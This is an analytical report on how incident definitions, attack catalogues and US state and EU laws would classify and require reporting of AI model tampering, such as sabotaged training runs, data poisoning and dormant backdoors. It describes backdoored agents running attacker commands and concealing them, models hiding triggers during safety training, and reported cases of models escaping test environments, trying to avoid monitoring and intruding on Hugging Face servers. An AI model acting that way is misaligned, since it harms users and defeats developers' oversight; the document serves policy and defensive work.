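A developer that discovers tampering has to decide who will investigate it and whom to tell outside the company. Security teams and AI safety bodies both have reason to be involved, but they define incidents differently. Security definitions usually cover any unauthorized act that endangers a system. Most AI definitions require that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. If an intern shuts down a colleague's training run, for example, the intern has clearly endangered a system, but no AI has harmed anybody.

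### What each definition depends on

NIST's glossary entry *Computer Security Incident* lists several definitions. Under the one from NIST's current incident response guide, an incident is an event that nobody had legal authority to cause and that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" an organisation's data or systems. The danger can be to their availability, their integrity or their confidentiality. Breaking the law or the organisation's own security rules also counts, as does an imminent threat of doing so.

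To jeopardise something is to endanger it, so this definition does not require damage. A model's weights are information, so altering them without authority is enough to count as an incident, whatever the model does afterwards. Another version in the glossary uses "potentially" instead of "imminently", which would cover much more remote dangers. An older NIST framework had a narrower definition, which counted an event only once the organisation had determined that its impact required a response. Under that wording, a faulty training run might not be an incident until somebody realised that the fault was an attack.

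The most widely used definitions of AI incidents and hazards come from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that "could plausibly lead to" such harm.

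These definitions do not depend on permission or intent. The OECD defines harm broadly. It counts financial losses and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, and it includes harm that happens during development, before anyone uses the system.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, has stricter rules on causation. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. They also consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If there is a risk but no qualifying event, they file the report as an "issue".

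Near misses are incidents in this database if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually is not a near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked. The event the worker stopped would therefore be an incident in the database but only a hazard for the OECD.

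### Techniques, vulnerabilities and incidents

Security specialists also maintain catalogues of the ways attackers can damage a system. A technique is a method of attack, such as data poisoning. A weakness is a type of flaw, such as accepting files without checking where they came from, and a vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product. An incident is something that happened to a particular victim at a particular time.

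A backdoor planted in a developer's model is an incident for the developer. It is also a vulnerability for customers who then install the model, even if nobody ever exploits it.

NIST's taxonomy of attack techniques, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life when they happen. It separates poisoning that damages a model generally from poisoning that targets particular inputs or plants a backdoor, and has another category for attacks that alter the model directly.

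*ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is closer to a working manual for defenders. Its entry on training data poisoning covers changes to examples, labels and user feedback. A separate entry on model poisoning includes direct edits to the weights and any other interference with training that changes how the model behaves or performs. That would cover much of what Tian's former colleagues allege, but not training jobs that simply stopped.

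ATLAS rates each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that real attackers have used it. Training data poisoning is rated "realized" even though no case has been confirmed in a leading language model, because the ratings cover AI systems of every kind. One of the catalogue's older cases is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. Poisoning a model is rated only "demonstrated", which is slightly odd because people poison data in order to poison a model.

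ATLAS also has case studies, which it labels as incidents or exercises. The label depends on who carried out the attack, and an incident does not need a known victim. Malicious models that unknown attackers uploaded to Hugging Face count as an incident, while Carlini and colleagues' work on expired web addresses counts as an exercise.

Some exercises are close to real attacks. In 2023 a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real companies. Employees of those companies asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to the models they uploaded and could replace them. ATLAS lists this as an exercise, but an outsider had gained control of the companies' models by deception, which would probably meet NIST's definition of an incident.

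OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes data and model poisoning. The list helps developers decide what to guard against, but it does not record attacks.

The remaining two catalogues, CWE and CVE, are general security systems run by MITRE. CWE lists types of weakness, and CVE numbers each known vulnerability in a particular product. Both can cover deliberate backdoors. In 2024, a backdoor planted in xz, a widely used compression tool, received a CVE number and the CWE label "embedded malicious code". A poisoned model fits that label less well, because its weights contain no code.

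Whether a flaw gets a CVE number can also depend on the company that makes the product. According to MITRE, researchers at Lumia Security extracted login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT. Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross the kind of security boundary required for a CVE, while Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as merely informative.

### Four cases

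The table applies each scheme to four cases. Most entries are judgements about how the rules would apply, since the organisations have not ruled on these exact cases.

| Scheme | ByteDance sabotage | Laboratory poisoning experiment | Poisoned page caught by a filter | Released model with a dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST incident definition | Incident | Not an incident | Usually not an incident | Incident, if somebody planted it without authority |
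| OECD definitions | Arguably an incident | Hazard | Hazard, if it could plausibly have caused harm | Hazard, perhaps an incident once it costs money |
| AI Incident Database | Mostly out of scope | Issue | Issue or out of scope | Issue |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Poisoning, for the altered models only | Poisoning | Attempted poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incident | Exercise | Incident, if the attacker was real | Incident, if the attacker was real |
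| OWASP list | Poisoning, for the altered models only | Poisoning | Attempted poisoning | Poisoning |
| CVE | No number | No number | No number | Possibly a number |
| CWE | Loose file permissions | Unchecked data | None, because the check worked | Embedded malicious code, loosely |

The ByteDance sabotage was a security incident even in Tian's own version of events. He stopped a colleague's jobs without permission, which harmed availability and very probably broke the company's rules. His valid login did not authorize him to interfere with other people's work. CVE does not apply because a CVE number describes a flaw in a product that other people might be running, and the altered software was for internal use.

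The AI definitions are harder to apply because the AI system was the target. Under the OECD's wording, the development of an AI system has to lead to harm, but here somebody harmed the development. The OECD's public incident monitor has departed from this wording at least once. *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (OECD, 2026) covers the engineer in Beijing who went to prison for deleting his employer's data, and it classifies the deletion as an AI incident because the system's development and use "were directly harmed". The classification is still defensible, because the definition's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad and the company lost money. The same reasoning would cover the ByteDance case.

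The AI Incident Database would probably exclude most of the case. Atherton and McGregor consider it out of scope when a company's AI programme exposes employees' data through ordinary access controls, because AI was the purpose of the programme and did not cause the leak. An employee killing a training job is a similar case. The dispute over what Tian did would not prevent inclusion, because the database accepts allegations and labels them as such.

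The alleged sabotage of LlamaGen fits the database better. If Tian did add noise to the language model he supplied, that model's faulty output spoiled the training of another model, so an AI system was part of the cause.

Researchers who poison their own models in a laboratory experiment have authority to do so, so the experiment is not a security incident under NIST's definition. The result is similar under the AI schemes, because nobody has been harmed. Atherton and McGregor file papers on theoretical attacks as issues and normally exclude demonstrations that cause no harm outside the test.

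The OECD's monitor has been less consistent. It labelled *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Models Can Inherit Hidden Behaviors Through 'Subliminal Learning'* (2025) and *AI Models Can Subliminally Transmit Biases and Unsafe Behaviors During Training* (2026) as hazards. Both reports cover models that pick up hidden habits from other models' output. But it labelled *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* (2025) as an incident, partly because the case involved "demonstrated exploits (even if simulated)". That reason is hard to reconcile with the definition of an incident, because a simulated attack has not harmed anybody.

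The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models classify the monitor's news stories, and that each event takes the label most of its articles received. Two similar experiments could therefore end up in different categories because journalists wrote about them differently.

**The page caught by a filter.** Security teams normally log a blocked attack as an event, as they would a malicious email that never reached an inbox. Under the OECD's definition, the blocked page is a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm, which is doubtful for a single page among billions. It would not count as a near miss in the AI Incident Database, because the filter is a built-in safeguard. It might count if the filter had let the page through and an outside researcher had warned the developer just in time.

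ATLAS is the most inclusive here. One of its incidents concerns criminals who altered company logos on fake websites to get past an AI phishing detector. They fooled one part of the detector, but other parts flagged the sites.

Some failed poisoning attempts are worth recording because one developer's filter does not protect another developer who collects the same poisoned web page. The record would be most useful if it included the page's location and how the first developer recognised it.

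A dormant backdoor is clearly a security incident if an employee or intruder planted it, because they altered the model without authority. The classification is less clear if the backdoor came from a web page. Publishing the page may have been lawful, and the developer's own software collected it and trained the model on it. But the developer never agreed to a hidden behaviour, and the attacker wrote the page to plant one. This probably still counts as endangering the model's integrity without authority, though a company that did not want to call it an incident could argue otherwise.

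The AI schemes mostly treat a dormant backdoor as a risk. It fits the AI Incident Database's definition of an issue almost exactly, since that definition covers harm "that has yet to occur or be detected". The OECD would call it a hazard, but it could become an incident without anyone using the trigger. If the developer found the backdoor, withdrew the model and lost customers, those losses would be financial harm resulting indirectly from the model's development. Read literally, the OECD's definition would turn almost any hazard into an incident once somebody paid to fix it, which the OECD is unlikely to have intended.

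### Who should handle tampering

MITRE treats attacks on AI as an extension of ordinary security. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, write that traditional models of cybersecurity "remain essential" but do not fully capture the new ways of attacking AI. There are strong practical reasons to put security teams in charge. They have experience handling evidence, which is needed to find out who altered the code or data and stop them from doing it again. They are also used to acting before anyone gets hurt.

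The ByteDance case shows the limits of relying on security staff, since the research team found the altered code. Poisoned web pages are even further from a security team's usual work, since there may be no break-in to investigate. A security team can establish that a file has changed, but it usually needs the people who train and test the model to work out what the model learned from that file.

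Those who want AI bodies to take the lead tend to start from an incident's consequences. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses an "effects-based" definition of an incident. It argues that reports can help AI oversight institutions notice new risks, check whether safety measures work and prevent repeats. Perset and Aranda similarly want countries to use the same terms so they can learn from each other's failures.

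Defining incidents by their effects has an advantage for tampering, because a developer often cannot tell sabotage from a bug. It can report the effects without first proving that somebody acted deliberately. But much tampering has no visible effect on users. A definition limited to actual harm would miss both a dormant backdoor and a sabotaged research project. Adding hazards to the definition would cover the backdoor but probably not the project.

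Recording such events in both security and AI incident systems would avoid having to choose between them. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports a federated system that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It proposes that mandatory reports include a standard set of information, which the other two kinds could also use. Some events are already recorded in both kinds of system. For example, ATLAS's case study on criminals who used stolen logins to sell access to language models links to an entry in the AI Incident Database.

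Reporting an attack as both a security incident and an AI incident would give the developer extra paperwork while it was trying to contain the attack. The same event might also appear twice in the statistics. A shared reference number would largely solve the double counting and reduce the paperwork.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. Companies may be willing to tell a closed group of security specialists what happened if they can stay anonymous. A public record that gives the model, the date and the behaviour could easily identify the company, and perhaps help other attackers use a backdoor before the developer fixes it. The company could file the security report immediately, and the public record could follow once the backdoor is fixed.

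Some cases need only one kind of record. If somebody only stopped training jobs, a security record is probably enough, because the model people eventually use is unaffected. A backdoor in a released model should be recorded as both a security incident and an AI incident, since the security record would help other developers block the same attack and the AI record would help people who study how models fail.

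### Where a developer can send a report

All the channels described here are voluntary, and they differ mainly in who can see the reports. MITRE (2024) set up its AI Incident Sharing initiative as a "safe space", modelled on CVE and on a system that airlines and regulators use to share safety data. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised results. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* lists model tampering and malicious data among the things companies can report there in confidence. MITRE (2025) planned reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities as a separate piece of work, so a developer that found both an attack and the flaw behind it might have to write two reports.

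The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from anyone, but it relies on published sources such as news articles, court filings and company statements, so a developer cannot use it to report an incident in confidence. The OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news, and the OECD is still developing a way for people to submit incidents. Anyone who finds a vulnerability can request a CVE number, usually through the company that makes the product.

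The catalogues of techniques are not places to report an attack as such, although ATLAS accepts proposed techniques and case studies from outside contributors.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not ByteDance. A supplier's poisoned dataset seems like something they should tell each other about, but the exchanges are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member has ever reported one.

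Governments have encouraged voluntary sharing as well. In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a playbook for exchanging information with companies and other governments about AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities. The playbook treats attacks on AI as part of cybersecurity, so a developer that followed it would be more likely to describe how the attacker got in than what the model had learned.

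### How many incidents there are

Reporting systems can also fail because they receive too many reports. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. Even 20,000 would be about 18 times the 1,140 incidents that the AI Incident Database had collected by 2025. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month that year and would need five years to reach 20,000 at that rate.

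Mills's unnamed sources counted cases in which a model did something that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as escaping from a test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. The total includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. None of the examples Mills gives involves sabotage of a training run or data poisoning, so the figure doesn't show how common tampering is.

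Heavy testing also makes large numbers easy to reach. Mills notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, nearly all of these would count as test results, not incidents.

A few of the cases were security incidents by any definition. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and PBS reported that OpenAI called this a "significant security incident". Because an AI system carried out the intrusion, the event belongs in both security and AI incident records more clearly than most tampering does.

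Reporting every page that a poisoning filter catches could similarly produce too many reports, because even an accurate filter would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Developers would do better to report confirmed attempts, or a pattern of similar pages, than everything their filters discard. Tampering with a training run has been publicly confirmed so rarely that the number of reports is no reason to exclude it from reporting.

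## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to report

California requires the developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The three laws define a "critical safety incident" almost identically, and very little tampering fits the definition. Most parts of the definition require actual harm. The only part that does not require harm applies when a model deceives its developer, but most tampering involves deception by a person instead.

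The other two states largely copied the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It treats any of these events as a critical safety incident:

- Somebody gets at a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk", which the law defines, comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
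- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, and this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

### Which models and developers the laws cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens, so it needed about 2 × 10²² operations, or about one five-thousandth of the threshold. Even the largest K2 model, with 379 billion weights and about 17 trillion tokens, took at most 4 × 10²⁵ operations before reinforcement learning.

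The projects in the ByteDance case were probably far below the threshold too. If each of 800 GPUs performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a good rate for an NVIDIA H100, the cluster would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company that sells one frontier model and several smaller ones has to report only incidents involving the frontier model. The laws mostly don't cover downstream users. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that companies that only host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it probably isn't a frontier developer either, because the definition depends on the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use.

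It is less clear when a model in training becomes a frontier model. The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a run planned for five times that amount would pass the threshold a fifth of the way through. But the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which implies that a model can qualify from the first day of training. Sabotage early in a very large run therefore may or may not count as sabotage of a frontier model.

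### Altered weights

Replacing a checkpoint with a doctored one plainly alters the weights, and so does adding random noise to a model, as Tian's former colleagues allege he did. Shutting down a training job does not alter them, since the developer can restart from unaltered weights.

Altered training code is probably covered as well. Suppose an employee rewrites the program that adjusts the weights so that it sometimes moves them the wrong way. The employee never opens the file that holds the weights, but the new code produces different weights, and nobody authorised the change.

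Data poisoning is harder to classify as modification of the weights. The developer's own program makes every adjustment to them, in a run the developer authorised. The law mentions modification alongside access and exfiltration (copying the weights out), which suggests it means someone tampering with the stored weights. And when an outsider poisons pretraining data, there is no finished model yet to modify.

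There are good arguments on the other side, though. SB 53's rule for counting computing power lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with "other material modifications", so the legislators evidently saw further training as a way to modify a model. The developer authorised the training, but not the hidden behaviour. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in line with its purposes, one of which is to warn the authorities of emerging risks.

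The broad reading is most convincing when an employee secretly adds poisoned examples to a fine-tuning dataset, because the employee has changed an existing model without permission. It is least convincing when the developer's own crawler collects a poisoned web page. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

The answer matters only if somebody is hurt. If a poisoned model gave a hospital the wrong drug dose whenever the trigger appeared, one injured patient would meet the injury requirement. If thieves used a backdoor to steal $900 million and nobody was injured, the theft would not count under this clause, even if somebody had clearly altered the weights.

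The injury must also result from the alteration. Suppose a coding agent with a backdoor puts a flaw in hospital software, criminals use the flaw to shut the system down, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. The developer could argue that the criminals caused the death. The patient's family could answer that the backdoor was meant to enable this kind of attack.

### Catastrophic harm and loss of control

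A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

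A backdoor could lead to such an incident. The agents trained by Hu and colleagues ran a command that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. If a frontier model did that on machines across a power grid or a payment network, the damage could exceed $1 billion. If the model was acting without supervision, it would arguably be carrying out a cyberattack.

Losses spread over many victims are harder to classify. If attackers used the same backdoor against 600 companies and each lost $2 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether this was one incident or 600. The developer could also argue that the model only wrote flawed code and that people carried out the attacks, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of the poisoned coding agent.

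SB 53 does not define loss of control. A model that responds to an attacker's trigger is arguably out of its developer's control, even though the attacker controls it. On that reading, the loss-of-control clause would cover a backdoor whether or not poisoned data counts as modifying the weights. The clause still requires death or bodily injury, so a dormant backdoor would not be reportable under it.

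### A model that deceives its developer

The deception clause is the most likely to cover a backdoor that nobody has used, because it requires no harm. A backdoor does make a model's test results misleading, but the clause requires the model to use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to subvert controls or monitoring. Until the backdoor is triggered, the model is arguably doing nothing to its developer.

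Whether the clause applies depends largely on what the backdoor does. A backdoor that produces gibberish conceals nothing and does not make a catastrophe more likely. The agents built by Syros and colleagues ran an attacker's command during a search and then reported only the search, but this deceived the user rather than the developer. The clause would fit much better if the developer's own engineers were using such an agent and the command switched off the company's monitoring.

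It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a backdoor that unlocks dangerous answers, like the one Souly and colleagues planted in Llama. In a frontier model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, the backdoor would defeat one of the developer's main controls and clearly increase catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether a model that refuses in tests and complies later is using a deceptive technique. The case for calling it deceptive would be stronger if the model had learned to hide its trigger during safety training, as some of the models in *Sleeper Agents* did.

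The exception for tests creates another problem, because a developer could search hard for a backdoor, find it early and not have to report it to the state. An audit designed to bring out hidden deception is the kind of test that the law excludes, so a developer that saw the deception only there would not have to report the backdoor on that evidence. It might have to if its logs showed the same behaviour with a real user.

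The clause does not cover deception by a human saboteur. Tian's former colleagues say that the altered code at ByteDance showed engineers normal values while it damaged the model. If so, the engineers were deceived by a person's code, not by the model.

### Deadlines and recipients

New York's law is the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois's is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois House approved it by 110 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Both states kept California's four kinds of incident and the 10²⁶ threshold, but they give developers much less time to report.

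| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The deadline runs from | Discovery of the incident | A finding that it happened, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
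| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois Act delays some other requirements until 2028 but sets no later date for incident reports, so that duty should begin with the rest of the law in January 2027.

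A report can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of what happened and why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In all three states, it also covers whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more, such as how the tampering happened.

The short deadlines leave developers little time for an early investigation. DWT advises developers to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, which may be impossible for a damaged training run. The deadline is easiest to meet when there has been an injury, because developers then have a visible event to investigate.

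The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. It does not require a developer to report a backdoor that could kill somebody tomorrow if nobody has been hurt yet and the deception clause does not apply. When the rule does apply, the developer must tell whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

All three laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and hid a reportable incident would break the law but would not risk these fines.

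### New York's earlier definition

New York nearly had a much broader rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have required developers to report any "safety incident", meaning actual critical harm or one of several events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of it. These included unauthorised access to the weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, "including controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model".

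An early print of the New York State Senate bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. That threshold is high, but developers would have had to report an incident even if it only increased the risk of such harm.

This wording would have suited tampering well. If an employee got past the access controls and planted a backdoor that helped people make a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report it before anyone used the backdoor. A poisoned web page that got through a data filter might also have qualified, because the filter is a technical control and it failed. The developer would not have had to decide whether the page had "modified" the weights, though whether the failure was "critical" would still have been debatable.

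The broader law would not have required developers to report a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, since such a backdoor does not make mass casualties more likely and so falls outside the definition. Sabotage that only delayed a training run would also have fallen outside it.

The early print also covered smaller models made by distillation, in which one model learns from a larger model's output and may acquire its hidden behaviors. The current laws cover a distilled model only if it crosses the 10²⁶ threshold itself.

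Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted by DWT, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the definition with California's. New York kept its short deadline, but the new definition removed most of the deadline's usefulness for reporting tampering.

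### What applies when there is nothing to report

California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. New York will require this from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2028. The framework must cover how developers protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services.

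A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose it promises that two people will approve every change to its training code, then lets an intern make changes alone, and the intern sabotages a training run. The sabotage might not be reportable, but the developer would have broken its promise. If the developer had followed its framework and the intern had bypassed the controls, the sabotage alone would not put the developer in breach. Developers have a lot of freedom over what they promise. The laws do not require them to promise to report every confirmed backdoor, but a developer that made that promise would have to keep it.

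DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. Auditors will see unredacted documents and examine the developer's internal controls, so they may find weaknesses that a saboteur could use. The audit covers the framework and related duties but not the section on incident reports, so auditors are not explicitly required to look for unreported incidents.

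Tampering could also appear in the regular summaries that large developers send the state, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a developer found a backdoor in its own coding agent and assessed the danger, the summary should mention it. All three laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that publicly described its model as low-risk while knowing of a serious backdoor could break that rule, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

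Employees can report some incidents that their company does not have to report. California and Illinois protect staff whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 define a critical safety incident more broadly than its company reporting rules do. Their definition covers general-purpose models of any size and includes unauthorised changes to weights that cause only property damage.

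The wider definition mainly affects who is protected, not what they can disclose, so it may not cover a report of a sabotaged research project. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who revealed a harmless backdoor that the company had lawfully kept quiet would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, if that applied. The amended New York act has no whistleblower provisions, although the early print of the bill did.

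California and Illinois also encourage developers to report critical safety incidents in models below the threshold, but this covers only the same four kinds of incident, not dormant backdoors or near misses. New York has no such clause. Members of the public can send reports in all three states, and officials may review them but don't have to.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement, lists wider access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's, but under the amended text that access is for other parts of government. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, due to begin in California in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. If a state receives only one or two reports in a year, it will be hard to publish anything useful without identifying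 the company involved.

### Whether the laws should wait for harm

Hochul's complaint about specificity is a serious argument for a reporting trigger based on harm. A developer can usually establish whether somebody has died, but it may need months to work out how dangerous a backdoor is. If it had 72 hours to decide and faced a fine of up to $3 million for repeatedly getting it wrong, it might report every odd result. The states would then receive many reports of ordinary bugs, in addition to reports of the test results and failed escapes that AI companies are already investigating by the tens of thousands.

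Collecting reports about backdoors that still work is also dangerous, because the state office holding them would be an attractive target for spies. The California Legislature justified keeping reports secret partly because they may contain information that could threaten public safety. Once a backdoor has been used in an attack, at least one adversary already knows about it, so there is less secrecy left to protect.

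But reporting tampering only after it causes harm defeats much of the purpose. The same legislature wanted officials to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If a developer finds a poisoned dataset but reports it only after someone has died, other developers may already have trained on it for months.

A reporting test based on harm can also miss incidents, because the developer has to connect the injury with the backdoor, and the injured person may be several companies removed from the developer. A hospital could know that a software failure killed a patient without knowing that an AI agent had written the faulty part, let alone that somebody had poisoned the agent. The developer might then learn of the backdoor and the death separately and never realise that it had something to report.

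The definition also treats similar dangers inconsistently. If a frontier model schemes against its developer and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. If a spy secretly trains the same model to help with a biological weapon, the developer may have no duty to report until somebody is injured, even though the danger could be just as great and a hostile government already knows how to use the model this way.

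In the deception clause, legislators already rely on developers to judge whether an event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". One fairly modest solution would be to add the same test to the clause on altered weights, as an alternative to death or injury, and to state that poisoning the training data counts as altering the weights. Developers would then have to report a confirmed backdoor that unlocked help with weapons, but not one that produced gibberish. The first report could leave out the trigger to limit the danger from leaks. These changes would not cover sabotage that only ruins a research project, but an emergency agency has little reason to hear about that within days.

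There is no sign that any of the states plans such a change. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53 every year, but only its definitions of a frontier model and its developers. New York's new office is better placed to pursue a change, because it can make rules and must include any amendments to the law it recommends in its annual report.

### Federal commitments

The federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The order also set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, run with the AI industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The clearinghouse could help if poisoned models produced flawed code, but a vulnerability in a program is different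 from a backdoor in the model that wrote it.

The government met leading AI companies in August to settle how the reviews would work and kept the resulting framework private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked for its publication. While the framework stays private, outsiders cannot tell whether it covers the reporting of tampering.

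Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Incident reporting is not one of the subjects it lists. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set control standards and hold board reviews in January.

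Better controls could make tampering harder, and an auditor might notice it. But an auditor's report to a company's board reaches the government or other developers only if somebody passes it on. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Congress also has binding proposals before it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, opens with a title on governing frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a separate bill from July, has a full name that ends in "and Reporting Act". Neither appears to have become law.

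California, New York and Illinois all allow officials to designate federal rules or guidance that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting duties, provided that the federal requirements for incident reports are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal regime to include independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

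Congress could also override the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy, describes a White House proposal to do this, which had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July. An earlier executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If such a challenge succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, American developers could lose even the narrow duty they have now.

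## What the EU's AI Act requires developers to report

Like the American state laws, the EU's AI Act ties incident reports to harm, so a dormant backdoor is not normally reportable as an incident. But the Act covers more kinds of harm than those laws, and it separately requires developers to protect their models from tampering. The European Commission can fine a developer of a large model for poor protection even if no harm resulted.

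### One definition, two reporting duties

According to Springlex's online copy of the law, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

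The EU definition covers some poisoning that California's clause on altered weights leaves out. If a poisoned recruitment tool rejected every applicant from one ethnic group, it would break EU discrimination law without injuring anyone. A theft of $900 million through a backdoor would probably count as serious harm to property. The word "indirectly" also makes it harder for a developer to argue that an incident falls outside the definition because criminals exploited a flaw written by the developer's backdoored coding agent.

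Sabotage fits this definition as badly as it fits the OECD's, because the AI system is the target of the harm rather than its cause.

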